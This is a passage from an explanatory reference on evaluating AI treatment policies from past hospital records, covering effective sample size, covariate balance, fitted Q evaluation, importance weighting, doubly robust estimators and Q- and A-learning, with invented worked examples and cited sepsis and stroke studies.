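Small effective samples are especially dangerous when researchers choose among many candidate policies. In their comparison of time steps, Sun and Tang found that estimated survival was close to 100% for the policies with the smallest effective samples and fell as the effective sample grew. Researchers who choose the policy with the highest estimate therefore tend to choose the one with the least evidence. To prevent this, Sun and Tang required a minimum effective sample size, which they set by hand because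 there is no agreed standard. On the test data, 11 of their 32 chosen policies still fell below the minimum. One of these had an effective sample size of 2.2 and an estimated survival of 96.9%, higher than the doctors' 94.1%.

The number of deaths also matters. About 6% of Sun and Tang's patients died, so the 48 effective patients behind their one-hour policy would include only about three deaths.

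The effective sample can be small even when the sequence is short. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated AI policies for preventing clots after a stroke, using the records of 44,894 patients from a larger Korean registry, with two decision points each. The effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the 44,894. Rhee traces this to the uneven use of the six treatments. Doctors gave 59% of patients a combination of two antiplatelet drugs but only 2.5% an anticoagulant alone, so few records are available to evaluate a policy that favours the anticoagulant.

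Rhee advises against relying on weighted estimates when the effective sample is below 10% of the total. A low percentage is a useful warning that a policy is far from current practice, but the percentage alone is not enough to determine whether the data are sufficient, since 10% is 40 patients in a sample of 400 and 4,000 in a sample of 40,000.

### Mapping support by decision point and subgroup

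A respectable overall figure can conceal a group of patients with no support at all. Imagine 1,000 patients for whom an AI policy recommends starting vasopressin now:

| Severity | Patients | Doctors started vasopressin | Deaths within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 600 | 180 (30%) | 60 |
| Severe | 300 | 60 (20%) | 60 |
| Most severe | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 240 (24%) | 180 |

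Doctors followed the recommendation in 24% of cases, but never for the sickest tenth of patients, who account for a third of the deaths. An estimate for all patients would therefore apply results from milder cases to the patients with the most to gain or lose.

The analyst should ask doctors why such a gap exists. If the sickest patients had a condition that makes vasopressin dangerous, the AI policy's recommendation to use it is probably wrong. If the gap reflects one hospital's habits, records from another hospital might fill it.

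Checking one trait at a time can miss a gap that appears only in a combination of traits, such as older age with kidney failure. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) describes an automated search called PoRT, which looks for groups of patients where one of the treatments is almost absent. It finds them with regression trees, which repeatedly split patients into two groups. The search starts with single traits and moves on to combinations, up to a limit the analyst sets. In the paper's example the limit was two traits, so the search could have missed a gap that takes three traits to describe.

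A sequence needs a separate check at each decision point. The analyst takes the patients whose care has followed the AI policy so far and counts how many went on to receive the next recommended action. *Using Longitudinal Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Complex Settings with Dynamic Interventions* (2018) describes a cumulative version of this check, which gives the share of patients at each time point whose probability of having followed the rule up to then is below 0.025. A patient with a probability that low is weighted to represent more than 40 patients. If every patient had an 80% chance of receiving the recommended action at each step, all of them would fall below 0.025 by the 17th step. A table of these shares would show a hospital how far into a stay the records can support an estimate.

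### Covariate balance

Even where support exists, the weights have to be right. One check is covariate balance. If the weights are correct, patients who received different actions should not differ on average in recorded traits such as age and blood pressure.

Suppose the records for the 1,000 patients given a useless drug in the invented example had also included frailty. Of the 500 who got the drug early, 100 were frail (20%). Of the 500 who did not, 400 were frail (80%). Robust patients had an 80% chance of early treatment, so each robust patient in the early group gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Frail patients had a 20% chance, so each gets 1/0.2 = 5. The early group now represents 400 × 1.25 = 500 robust patients and 100 × 5 = 500 frail ones. The same procedure balances the other group by making it half frail too. Weighting reduces the effective sample size, so the 500 patients in the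 early group now provide as much information as 320 unweighted patients.

In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) applied this check to the standard sepsis data. Each patient had up to 18 four-hour steps, and at each step doctors chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drug doses. The researchers trained a model to predict the doctors' choices, built weights from its predictions and compared the recorded traits of patients who had received different sequences of treatment. The groups in such a comparison quickly become tiny, because three steps with 25 possible actions allow 15,625 sequences.

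Analysts usually divide the difference between the groups' averages for a trait by the trait's standard deviation, and many accept a result below 0.25. Spear and colleagues divided by the standard error instead, which shrinks as the sample grows. Even with perfect balance and a large, well-behaved sample, chance alone would push that ratio above 0.25 about 80% of the time, so exceeding 0.25 is weak evidence of imbalance. They concede that applying the 0.25 cut-off to their ratio is not rigorous, and therefore also checked whether weighting made the groups more alike.

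On the test data, the weights improved the balance of the typical trait for the first two steps only. From then on, the weighted groups were less alike than the unweighted ones. The researchers repeated the analysis with fluids alone, which cut the number of actions from 25 to 5, and the improvement lasted four steps. They also shortened the trajectories:

| Trajectory cut to | Steps with better balance, 25 actions | Steps with better balance, fluids alone |
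|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 2 | 2 |
| 5 steps | 2 | 5 |
| 8 steps | 3 | 4 |
| 13 steps | 2 | 4 |

Shortening helped in only two cases, the eight-step version with 25 actions and the five-step version with fluids alone. Spear and colleagues warn that these improvements may be flukes, and they used only two random splits of the data.

Spear and colleagues show that two common ways of handling extreme weights, capping them and rescaling them, do not really improve balance at the later steps of a sequence, although balance appears to improve throughout. Once almost every weight has hit the cap, for example, almost all the weights are equal, and the comparison is nearly the same as an unweighted one.

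They conclude that existing studies of this kind are at high risk of bias, that the existing balance measures are too noisy over long sequences to assess them, or both. In any of these cases, they say, the studies cannot count as statistically robust. The results aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct, because sparse data alone could make the measures fail after a few steps. Even then, there would be reason to doubt an estimate of the AI policy's value over 18 steps, because it would rely on the same unstable weights.

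Spear and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the balance check tests for hidden confounding. The 1,000 patients provide a counterexample. Suppose that the records contain age but not frailty, that half the robust patients and half the frail ones are over 70, and that doctors ignore age when prescribing. Half of each treatment group is then over 70, so the only recorded trait balances perfectly. But 20% of the early group is frail, compared with 80% of the other group, and the useless drug still appears to raise survival by 18 points.

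More recorded traits would not solve the problem. If patients over 70 have a 30% chance of treatment, weighting each treated one by 1/0.3 restores their original number, whatever else influenced the doctors. Correct weights will therefore balance every trait used to build them, even when an unrecorded one remains badly unbalanced. In their proof, Spear and colleagues assume that the weights leave out a trait and the check includes it. Such a check would expose the omission, but only if somebody had recorded the trait. The balance check is good for catching a faulty model of the doctors' choices or a recorded trait that the analyst forgot to use.

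### When support is missing

One response is to restrict the AI policy to actions that doctors have taken often enough in similar patients. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a procedure called PROP-RL and applies it to 36,570 hospital stays of patients who needed oxygen. Each day, for up to eight days, doctors decided whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed excess fluid. The procedure discourages actions that doctors rarely took, and it leaves the choice to the doctors where it estimates that neither option would change the outcome much.

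The resulting policy sorted patients into 60 states. It deferred to doctors in 36 of them and recommended what most doctors chose in 22. In the remaining two, it recommended a diuretic, although doctors gave one only about 35% of the time. Because the policy was close to current practice, its effective sample size was 3,168 out of 6,805 test stays. Without the deferral, no candidate policy had an effective sample size of 10% or more of the data used to select it.

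Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, with an interval for the difference that just includes zero. For the 2,152 stays that passed through either of the two unusual states, the estimate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an effective sample size of 550. This larger gain calls for caution because earlier treatment could have affected which patients reached those states, so a doctor could not identify this group at admission. These patients were also older and had mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues think may explain the doctors' reluctance to give diuretics. If doctors gave the drug mainly to those who looked strong enough to tolerate it, the treated patients would have done better anyway.

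Restricting the policy to common actions rules out finding a better treatment that doctors have hardly tried, and the records can't be used to measure how much benefit is lost. In a test bed like ICU-Sepsis, the restriction appears to lose nothing. Alif and colleagues prove that this is because the designers modeled rarely tried actions as an average of the common ones, which can never be better than the best common action.

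Researchers can also shorten the horizon, for example by evaluating a policy of following the AI for the first 16 hours and leaving the rest to the doctors. With an 80% match rate at each step, about 1,580 of 3,855 patients would match for all four steps, compared with 69 for all 18. The outcome can still be death within 28 days. But the estimate doesn't cover the AI's later recommendations, and even two steps can be too many when doctors rarely choose the recommended drug, as in Rhee's stroke registry.

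Analysts can also evaluate one departure at a time, for example by estimating what would happen if doctors started vasopressin when the AI first recommended it and then continued with usual care. Patients' treatment no longer has to match the AI's recommendations before or after that decision, so analysts can use far more records. The result applies only to that departure followed by usual care. Adding up the gains from several departures would not give the value of the whole policy, because starting vasopressin early changes the norepinephrine dose and therefore later decisions.

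If doctors have almost never taken the recommended action, a trial is the only way to learn its effect without extrapolating. The vasopressin trial in Utah and Idaho generates data on such an action by having hospitals recommend the drug at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1, well below the guideline range. A trial costs money, takes years, and can test only a few rules. It also exposes patients to the departure before anyone knows whether it helps. Because the records barely contain the action, evidence that it is safe has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier trials of the same drug in other patients.

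## Estimating the AI policy's value from past records

If the records contain enough patients who received the recommended actions, an analyst can try to estimate how everyone would fare under the AI policy. The usual methods assume no unrecorded confounding. Even when that is true, averaging the outcomes of patients whose care matched the AI's recommendations gives the wrong answer. An invented example with two decisions, small enough to solve by hand, shows why.

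### A two-stage example

A hospital has treated 1,000 patients with the same illness. The protocol is to start drug A, and the AI policy is to start drug B. A day later, doctors check whether the patient has responded, then either continue the drug unchanged or escalate by adding another. The protocol and the AI policy both escalate if the patient has not responded and continue unchanged otherwise, so they differ only in the first drug.

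Doctors started 500 patients on A and the other 500 on B, without regard to how ill they were. On A, 40% responded, compared with 60% on B. Doctors did not always follow the escalation rule. They continued treatment unchanged for 90% of responders but escalated it for only 50% of non-responders. Survival depended only on the response and on what the doctors did next.

| First drug | Responded? | Next step | Patients | Survivors |
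|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Continue | 180 | 162 (90%) |
| A | Yes | Escalate | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| A | No | Escalate | 150 | 90 (60%) |
| A | No | Continue | 150 | 75 (50%) |
| B | Yes | Continue | 270 | 243 (90%) |
| B | Yes | Escalate | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| B | No | Escalate | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| B | No | Continue | 100 | 50 (50%) |

Under the AI policy, 60% of patients would respond and continue, and the other 40% would escalate. Under the protocol, the shares would be 40% and 60%. The true values are:

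- AI policy: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78%
- protocol: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72%
- current practice: 715 survivors out of 1,000 = 71.5%

The AI policy therefore improves survival by 6.5 points over current practice. Only about half of that comes from drug B. If doctors started B for everyone but kept escalating treatment as they do now, survival would be 74.8%, a gain of 3.3 points. The other 3.2 points come from following the escalation rule, which is already in the protocol.

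Suppose an analyst runs a concordance analysis. The matching patients are the 270 who responded to B and continued, and the 100 who did not respond and escalated. Of these 370, 303 survived (81.9%), compared with 412 of the other 630 (65.4%). The gap is 16.5 points, about two and a half times the real gain over current practice.

The comparison is biased, even though the records are complete, because doctors agreed with the AI more often when the patient was already doing well. Responders make up 60% of the patients who start B but 73% of the matching group, because 90% of responders stayed in that group, compared with 50% of non-responders. An analyst can correct the imbalance by modelling the course of treatment or by weighting the patients.

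### Modelling the course of treatment

The modelling approach is the g-formula, the same calculation that gave the right answer in the HIV example. For the AI policy it is:

value = Σ P(response | B) × P(survival | B, response, the AI's next step)

Of all 500 patients who started B, 300 responded. Among the patients whose treatment matched the AI policy, 90% of responders survived after continuing, and 60% of non-responders survived after escalating. Weighting these survival rates by the proportions of responders and non-responders among everyone who started B gives an estimate of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%.

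With more decisions, the sum has to cover every possible history. A single measurement with two possible values at each of 18 steps produces 262,144 histories, far more than there are patients. Analysts therefore fit a model of how patients change after each action and use it to simulate patients under the AI policy. Jiang and Li (2016) observe in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that estimates from such models vary relatively little from sample to sample. However, the estimates can be biased, and the bias is hard to measure from the data when the model is too simple for the disease.

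Fitted Q evaluation estimates the AI policy's value without simulating every measurement. It works backwards from the last decision, using Q, the expected outcome of taking a given action now and following the AI policy afterwards, and V, the expected outcome of following the AI policy from now on.

- Q(history, action) = average V at the next decision, among patients with that history who received that action
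- V(history) = Σ π(action | history) × Q(history, action)

Here π is the probability that the AI policy takes the action, the sum runs over the possible actions, and V after the last decision is the patient's actual outcome. Any intermediate rewards are added to the first line.

In the example, the analyst begins with the second decision. For patients on B, Q is 90% for continuing after a response and 60% for escalating after no response. The AI would take those actions, so V is 90% for every responder and 60% for every non-responder, whatever their doctors actually did. The analyst then moves back to the first decision and averages V over the 300 responders and 200 non-responders who started on B, which gives 78%.

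Real patient histories vary too much for simple averages, so analysts use a regression or neural network instead, and the estimate can depend on the form of the model. Suppose escalation lowers survival by 20 percentage points in responders and raises it by 10 in non-responders. An analyst pools patients on both drugs at the second decision and fits a regression that assumes escalation changes everyone's survival by the same amount, which gives an estimated gain of about 2 points for everyone. The estimated value of the AI policy is then 75.1% instead of 78%. The estimate for a policy of starting B and escalating for everyone is 76.3%, although its true value is 66%, so the analyst would prefer the worse policy. More patients would not fix the error, because this regression cannot represent an effect that differs between responders and non-responders.

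A long sequence also requires Bellman completeness. Each backward step creates a new quantity to predict, and the chosen type of model must be able to represent each one. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that researchers can rarely check this condition in practice. For linear models, Steier suggests checking whether prediction errors on held-out data grow with the number of steps, which would be a sign that the model is too simple.

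Some studies skip this separate evaluation and report the values that the learning algorithm produced during training. These tend to be too high because the algorithm chooses the action with the highest estimated value, which favours actions it has overestimated. In the Korean stroke registry, Rhee found that estimates from the training values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation, across about 450 training runs.

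Even fitted Q evaluation gave Rhee an unstable estimate. For disability one year after a stroke, the AI policy's estimated gain over the doctors was 0.0133, on a scale where one grade of disability counts as 0.167. Rhee then subtracted from each patient's outcome the disability that a model predicted from their condition at admission, and the estimated gain fell to −0.0004. Subtracting a number fixed at admission cannot change the true difference between two policies for the same patients, because it shifts both values equally. Rhee attributes the drop to "reward-embedded confounding", in which the outcome measure partly reflects how ill patients were at the start. A simpler explanation is that the original estimate did not fully adjust for severity, even though severity was in the records. The AI policy itself may also have changed, since its training depends on the outcome measure.

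### Weighting the patients whose care matched

The weighting approach needs no model of survival. It uses the matching patients' actual outcomes and adjusts how much each patient counts. A patient's importance weight multiplies one ratio for each decision:

w = Π [probability that the AI policy takes the recorded action ÷ probability that doctors take it]

The AI policy in the example always takes the same action in the same situation, so the numerator of each ratio is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Doctors started B half the time and continued it for 90% of responders, so a matching responder gets a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.9) = 2.22. They escalated for half of non-responders, so a matching non-responder gets a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4, and everyone else gets a weight of 0.

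The 270 responders now represent 600 patients and the 100 non-responders represent 400, the mix that drug B would produce if all 1,000 received it. The weighted number of survivors is 243 × 2.22 + 60 × 4 = 780, so the estimated survival rate is 78%. Weighting leaves a smaller effective sample, about 341 of the 1,000 patients.

Two versions of the estimator differ in what they divide by. With Y equal to 1 for a survivor and 0 for a death, and n the number of patients:

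- importance sampling = Σ wY / n
- weighted importance sampling = Σ wY / Σ w

The weights in the example add up to exactly 1,000, so importance sampling and weighted importance sampling give the same estimate. The estimates would differ if, by chance, doctors had escalated for 120 of the 200 non-responders on B instead of 100. With 60% of the 120 surviving, the weights would add up to 1,080 and the weighted survivors to 828. Importance sampling would then give 82.8%, and weighted importance sampling 76.7%. If every patient had survived, importance sampling with these weights would have given a survival rate of 108%.

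Weighted importance sampling always gives an estimate within the possible range, and its estimates usually vary less from sample to sample than those of ordinary importance sampling. It is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the number of patients grows. If only one patient's care matched the AI policy, the estimate would be 0% or 100%, whatever that patient's weight.

Both versions become unreliable over long sequences. Jiang and Li warn that the variance of importance sampling typically grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If a study assigns rewards for improvement along the way, analysts can reduce the variance by weighting each reward only for the decisions made before it, but this does not help when the only outcome is survival at the end.

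### Modelling how doctors choose

The weights were right because we knew how often doctors took each action. With real records we don't, so analysts estimate it by fitting a model of the doctors' choices, called the behaviour model. The important property of this model is calibration, meaning that among decisions where it gives a 30% chance of escalation, doctors escalated about 30% of the time.

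Small errors in the model of doctors' choices can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose the model estimates that doctors escalate for 40% of non-responders, when the true figure is 50%. Each matching non-responder then gets a weight of 5 instead of 4. Importance sampling gives 84%, which nearly doubles the apparent gain over current practice, from 6.5 to 12.5 percentage points. Weighted importance sampling gives 76.4%, which is too low.

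A model can also be well calibrated on average and still give the wrong weights. Doctors followed the AI's escalation rule for 370 (74%) of the 500 patients on B. A model that predicts 74% for each of them is right on average, but it gives all the matching patients the same weight, and the estimate goes back to 81.9%. Analysts therefore need to check calibration separately for responders and non-responders, and for any other trait that affects both the doctors' choices and the outcome.

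In a simulated task where an agent moves around a map for 15 steps, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues found that an average error of only 0.06 in the estimated action probabilities could put the value estimate off by more than 50% (*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, 2018).

They then compared behaviour models on sepsis records, with the usual 25 dose combinations. One was a neural network. Another, a nearest-neighbours model, finds the most similar patients and counts what their doctors did. The researchers measured the distance between predicted and actual choices on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap).

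| Severity score | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.213 | 0.129 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| 10 to 13 | 0.399 | 0.210 |
| 14 to 23 | 0.426 | 0.199 |

The neural network's estimates of how likely doctors were to choose each treatment were worst for the sickest patients, who contribute many of the deaths. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that changes every patient's weight by the same proportion, but not one that grows with severity. Nobody knows the doctors' true probabilities, so Raghu and colleagues estimated them from the nearest neighbours of each patient in a held-out set, which somewhat favours the nearest-neighbour method in the comparison.

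Their next test used actual outcomes instead of that measure. They split the patients at random into two halves, treated the care given in one half as the policy to evaluate, estimated its value from the other half, and compared the estimate with the first half's actual outcomes. With weighted importance sampling, the mean squared error was 2.48 using nearest neighbours and 4.04 using the neural network. This was an easy test because the two halves had received nearly the same care. An AI policy that departs from current practice would be harder to evaluate.

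### Combining the two approaches

A doubly robust estimator starts with the value from an outcome model, usually one from fitted Q evaluation, then uses the weights to correct the model's mistakes:

value = average V at the start + average over patients of Σ w × (V at the next decision − Q at this one)

The sum runs over a patient's decisions, and in each term w covers the decisions up to that point. As before, V after the last decision is the actual outcome, and any reward along the way is added to V. The bracket is a prediction error, the difference between the model's prediction and what happened next.

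The faulty regression that valued the AI policy at 75.1% predicts 87.8% survival for responders who continue and 56.0% for non-responders who escalate. The actual rates are 90% and 60%, so the predictions are 2.2 and 4.0 points too low. With the right weights, the groups count for 60% and 40% of patients, so the correction is 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.4 × 4.0 = 2.9 points, which brings the estimate back to 78%. If the outcome model had been right and the weights wrong, the prediction errors would have averaged zero in each group, and the estimate would have been 78% whatever the weights.

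The estimator gets its name from needing only one of the two models to be right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for sequences of decisions, the remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors when both are wrong. Combining the faulty regression with the behaviour model that predicts 74% for everyone gives 77.8%. The regression alone was 2.9 points too low and the weights alone were 3.9 points too high, but the combined estimate is off by 0.2 points. With larger errors or more extreme weights, the result can be much worse.

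Jiang and Li prove that their doubly robust estimator is unbiased when the probabilities behind the recorded actions are known exactly. A company that logs the probabilities its own software used can meet that condition, but a hospital cannot. Jiang and Li also require that the patients used for the evaluation were not used to train the AI policy or the outcome model. Otherwise, the AI policy may partly fit chance outcomes in particular patients, which would inflate its estimated value.

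Adding an outcome model can increase the error. Raghu and colleagues ran a harder version of their test, in which the policy they evaluated was the care given to patients who never received blood-pressure drugs. Weighted importance sampling with nearest neighbours had a mean squared error of 2.04. The doubly robust estimator had an error of 3.90, whichever behaviour model they used, because a poor outcome model dominated the result. This version of the test is also flawed, because patients who never needed the drugs were probably less ill, so their outcomes are a doubtful guide to how all patients would have fared without the drugs.

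### When the estimators agree

Researchers often run several estimators and are reassured if all of them favour the AI. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* describes a dosing policy that scored higher than the doctors on weighted importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation and a doubly robust estimator. These estimators fail in different ways, so their agreement is some evidence that neither extreme weights nor a bad outcome model produced the result. Zhao accepts agreement as a diagnostic but warns against using it to justify ignoring the assumptions the estimators share.

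In the useless-drug example from the start of this reference, when frailty is missing from the records, an outcome model puts survival under early treatment at 84% instead of the true 75%. Weighting also gives 84%, because doctors treated half the patients early, so each of the 420 survivors in that half counts twice. The doubly robust estimate starts at 84% and stays there because the average prediction error is zero. The three estimators calculate the same quantity from the recorded data in different ways, and that quantity equals the policy's value only if there is no unrecorded confounding.

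In sepsis, there are good reasons to doubt the assumption that the records contain all the information that guided treatment. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) describes this assumption as likely to fail in MIMIC-III, a widely used American database of intensive-care records. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) identifies one gap in the records. Doctors often stop blood-pressure drugs because a dying patient has moved to comfort care, but no label distinguishes this from stopping because the patient has improved.

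The effect could reverse a conclusion. In the two-stage example, 100 patients on B did not respond and did not escalate, and 50 of them survived. Suppose 30 of the 100 had moved to comfort care and died. Then 50 of the other 70 survived, or 71%, compared with 60% of those who escalated, so escalation would look harmful for patients still in active treatment. An analyst without the comfort-care label would find that escalation raises survival by 10 points, whichever estimator they used.

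Agreement may be less reassuring than it looks even on statistical grounds. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, tested a policy in which a language model proposes doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs and a separate value model chooses among the proposals. They scored survival as +1 and death as −1, shrinking the score by 1% for each additional four-hour step. On 500 held-out patients from MIMIC-III, both of their estimators favoured the AI:

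| Policy | Doubly robust | Fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| AI policy | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Gain | 0.214 | 0.118 |

The interval for the doubly robust gain, 0.091 to 0.300, excludes zero. But Pei and colleagues used the same fitted Q predictions in both columns, so the two are not independent. The doubly robust value for the AI policy is the 0.685 from fitted Q evaluation plus a weighted correction of 0.196. By the end of treatment, when the outcome is observed, the weights had an effective sample size of 1.9 patients out of 500, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. The researchers had also capped the ratio at each step, and 47% of the ratios hit the cap.

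Other figures in the same study show how unstable the correction was. A numerical model trained to imitate the doctors scored −0.481 on the doubly robust estimator, far below the doctors, but 0.583 on fitted Q evaluation, slightly above them. A policy of random doses scored −1.498, below the scale's minimum of −1. The AI policy's score of 0.881 is also hard to believe. The average test stay had between nine and ten steps, so a policy that saved every patient would score only about 0.92 if stays kept their recorded lengths. A score of 0.881 would therefore mean that about 98% of patients survived, compared with the 84.8% who actually did.

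Pei and colleagues acknowledge the low effective sample size and say that their figures are not treatment effects or changes in mortality. They also tried the language model on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, refitting the numerical parts and keeping the policy close enough to local practice to avoid extreme weights. The estimated gain shrank to 0.058, and its interval included zero.

Results from other evaluations of sepsis policies have also varied with the method. *Position* (2024), a critical reassessment of the field, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The ranking of algorithms changed with the evaluation metric and with how researchers set up the problem, and in some cases random policies scored higher than trained ones. The thesis *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compares three ways of learning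 a policy. Its estimates varied substantially, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

Researchers still sometimes use weighting. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used weighted importance sampling to compare an AI policy with the doctors' care of 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Its confidence interval, obtained by resampling the data 10,000 times, reflects chance but not confounding.

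### When the AI has less information than the records

A recorded factor can also be unavailable to the AI when the AI is in use. A hospital may bar the AI from using patients' income, for example, or doctors may write an observation in notes that the AI does not receive. Kim and colleagues study this problem, known as runtime confounding. Unlike unrecorded confounding, it can be solved, because the analyst still has the factor.

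Suppose doctors in the two-stage example write down whether the patient has responded, but the AI cannot read their notes. It can no longer tell which patients need escalation. Its best policy is to start B and never escalate, which gives 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74% survival.

An analyst might drop the response from the evaluation as well, reasoning that the AI will not have it. Doctors continued unchanged for 370 patients on B, of whom 293 survived, so the estimate would be 79.2%, higher than the 78% for the policy that does use the response. This repeats the error from the start of the example, because doctors were more likely to continue unchanged when the patient had responded.

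Kim and colleagues' solution is to use different information in the two halves of each ratio:

ratio = probability that the AI takes the action, given what the AI has ÷ probability that doctors take it, given the full record

Responders who continued on B still have a weight of 2.22, and non-responders who continued have a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4. The weighted number of survivors is 243 × 2.22 + 50 × 4 = 740, which gives the correct 74%. The same principle applies to fitted Q evaluation, where the outcome model keeps the response as an input and the response is left out only when choosing the AI's action. Analysts should therefore give both the behaviour model and the outcome model everything in the record that could have influenced a doctor's decision at the time, including notes the AI will never read.

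The hospital loses 4 percentage points of survival (78% versus 74%) by keeping the response from the AI. Kim and colleagues propose estimating this kind of loss by learning one policy with the missing factor and one without it on part of the data, then comparing them on the rest. They have tested their methods in simulations. Their rule of thumb is to collect the factor if its estimated benefit minus its cost is above zero. That is lenient, because if a factor were only just worth its cost, the estimate would still be positive about half the time by chance. In the example, the hospital would have to decide whether four more survivors per hundred patients justify asking doctors to record the response in a form the AI can use.

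## Comparing the AI with simpler adaptive rules

An AI policy may beat a fixed treatment plan only because it adapts to the patient at all. A one-line rule that also adapts might do just as well, and doctors could remember it and check it. In the two-stage example, eight plans use no information except whether the patient responded to the first drug. Their true survival rates are:

| Second step | Start with A | Start with B |
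|---|---|---|
| Continue for everyone | 66% | 74% |
| Escalate for everyone | 64% | 66% |
| Escalate for non-responders only | 72% | 78% |
| Escalate for responders only | 58% | 62% |

The best plan that ignores the response is to start B and continue it for everyone, which gives 74%. A hypothetical AI policy that uses 50 measurements achieves 79%. Starting B and escalating for non-responders achieves 78%, so acting on the response accounts for 4 of the AI policy's 5 points over the fixed plan. The last point may still be worth having, but confirming a 1-point gain takes roughly 25 times as many patients as confirming a 5-point gain.

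The AI's extra complexity sometimes seems to help. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated the treatment of advanced prostate cancer with the drug abiraterone. Their simple rule, AT50, pauses the drug when a blood marker called PSA falls below half its starting value and resumes it when PSA returns to its starting value. The mean time until the cancer progressed was 15.81 months with fixed treatment, 29.58 with AT50 and 50.35 with reinforcement learning. Comparing the AI only with fixed treatment would have shown a gain of about 35 months, but hidden that AT50 achieves about 14 of them.

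The result depends on how progression is defined. Under another definition, a trivial rule tied with reinforcement learning at 53.79 months, while AT50 reached 52.60 months. Simple rules are not always more robust. When Xie and colleagues added random errors of up to about 20% to the PSA readings, AT50 did only slightly better than continuous treatment. The AI policy also lost much of its benefit, unless the researchers had trained it on readings with such errors. Outside the simulator, the evidence for AT50 comes from a pilot trial with 17 patients.

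To compare the AI fairly with a simple rule, analysts should tune the rule on the same training records as the AI and test both on the same new patients. An AI that recommends early vasopressin, for example, should beat both the guideline's norepinephrine threshold and the single threshold that performs best in the training data.

### Deriving a short rule with Q-learning

Statisticians have developed several ways to find good adaptive treatment strategies from data, and these can supply the simple rules. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, credit Murphy (2003) and Robins (2004) with pioneering the field. One of the most common methods, Q-learning, came from computer science. It works backwards from the last decision, as fitted Q evaluation does, but it assumes that patients will get the best available action at each later decision instead of the one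 the AI policy would choose. For two decisions:

- Q₂(history, action) = average outcome among patients with that history who received that action
- V₂(history) = the highest Q₂ among the possible actions
- Q₁(first drug) = average V₂ among patients who started on that drug

In the two-stage example, the analyst begins with the second decision. Among responders, 90% survive if they continue and 70% if they escalate, so continuing is best and V₂ is 90%. Among non-responders, 60% survive if they escalate and 50% if they continue, so escalating is best and V₂ is 60%.

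The analyst then averages these values over all the patients who started each drug. Q₁ is 72% for A and 78% for B, which match the values of the protocol and the AI policy respectively. The resulting rule is to start B and escalate if the patient has not responded after a day. This matches the AI policy in the example, so the AI would add nothing to this simple rule.

When histories are more varied, analysts replace the averages with regressions, which can fit poorly at earlier decisions because they predict outcomes assuming the best action is chosen later. Suppose the benefit of escalating rises in a straight line with a severity score, from negative at low scores to positive at high ones. The best rule escalates only patients above some score, so the gain is zero up to that score and rises afterwards, a pattern that a straight line can't fit. Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2012), in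 *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, show that the correct model for the first decision can be highly nonlinear even when a linear model is correct for the second.

More flexible regressions reduce this risk, but they may produce rules that doctors can't read. Schulte and colleagues suggest fitting a small decision tree to a complex model's output to see what drives its recommendations. The hospital could also compare the tree with the full model, and use the tree instead if its estimated value is close to the model's.

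### Methods that rely on fewer models

An analyst choosing between two actions only needs to know the difference between their expected outcomes, known as the contrast. In the two-stage example, the contrast for escalating is −20 points for responders and +10 for non-responders. Advantage learning, or A-learning, models the contrast and does not need a correct model of survival itself. Robins modelled the contrast with a reference treatment, while Murphy modelled the regret, the expected loss from not taking the best action.

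A-learning is useful when survival depends on the patient's condition in a complicated way but the effect of treatment is simple. In this invented example, escalation raises survival by 5 points for everyone:

| Severity | Patients | Escalated | Survival if escalated | Survival if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 20 | 95% | 90% |
| Moderate | 100 | 20 | 95% | 90% |
| Severe | 100 | 80 | 55% | 50% |

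A Q-learning regression that assumes survival falls in a straight line from mild to severe estimates that escalation *lowers* survival by 2.4 points, so the analyst would advise against it. The simplest form of A-learning leaves out the survival model and uses the probability p that doctors escalate, which is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 in the three groups. With A equal to 1 for patients who escalated and 0 for the others, and Y for survival:

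contrast = Σ (A − p) × Y / Σ (A − p) × A

This gives the correct 5 points. Fuller versions of A-learning model survival without the treatment as well as doctors' choices, and only one of the two models needs to be right.

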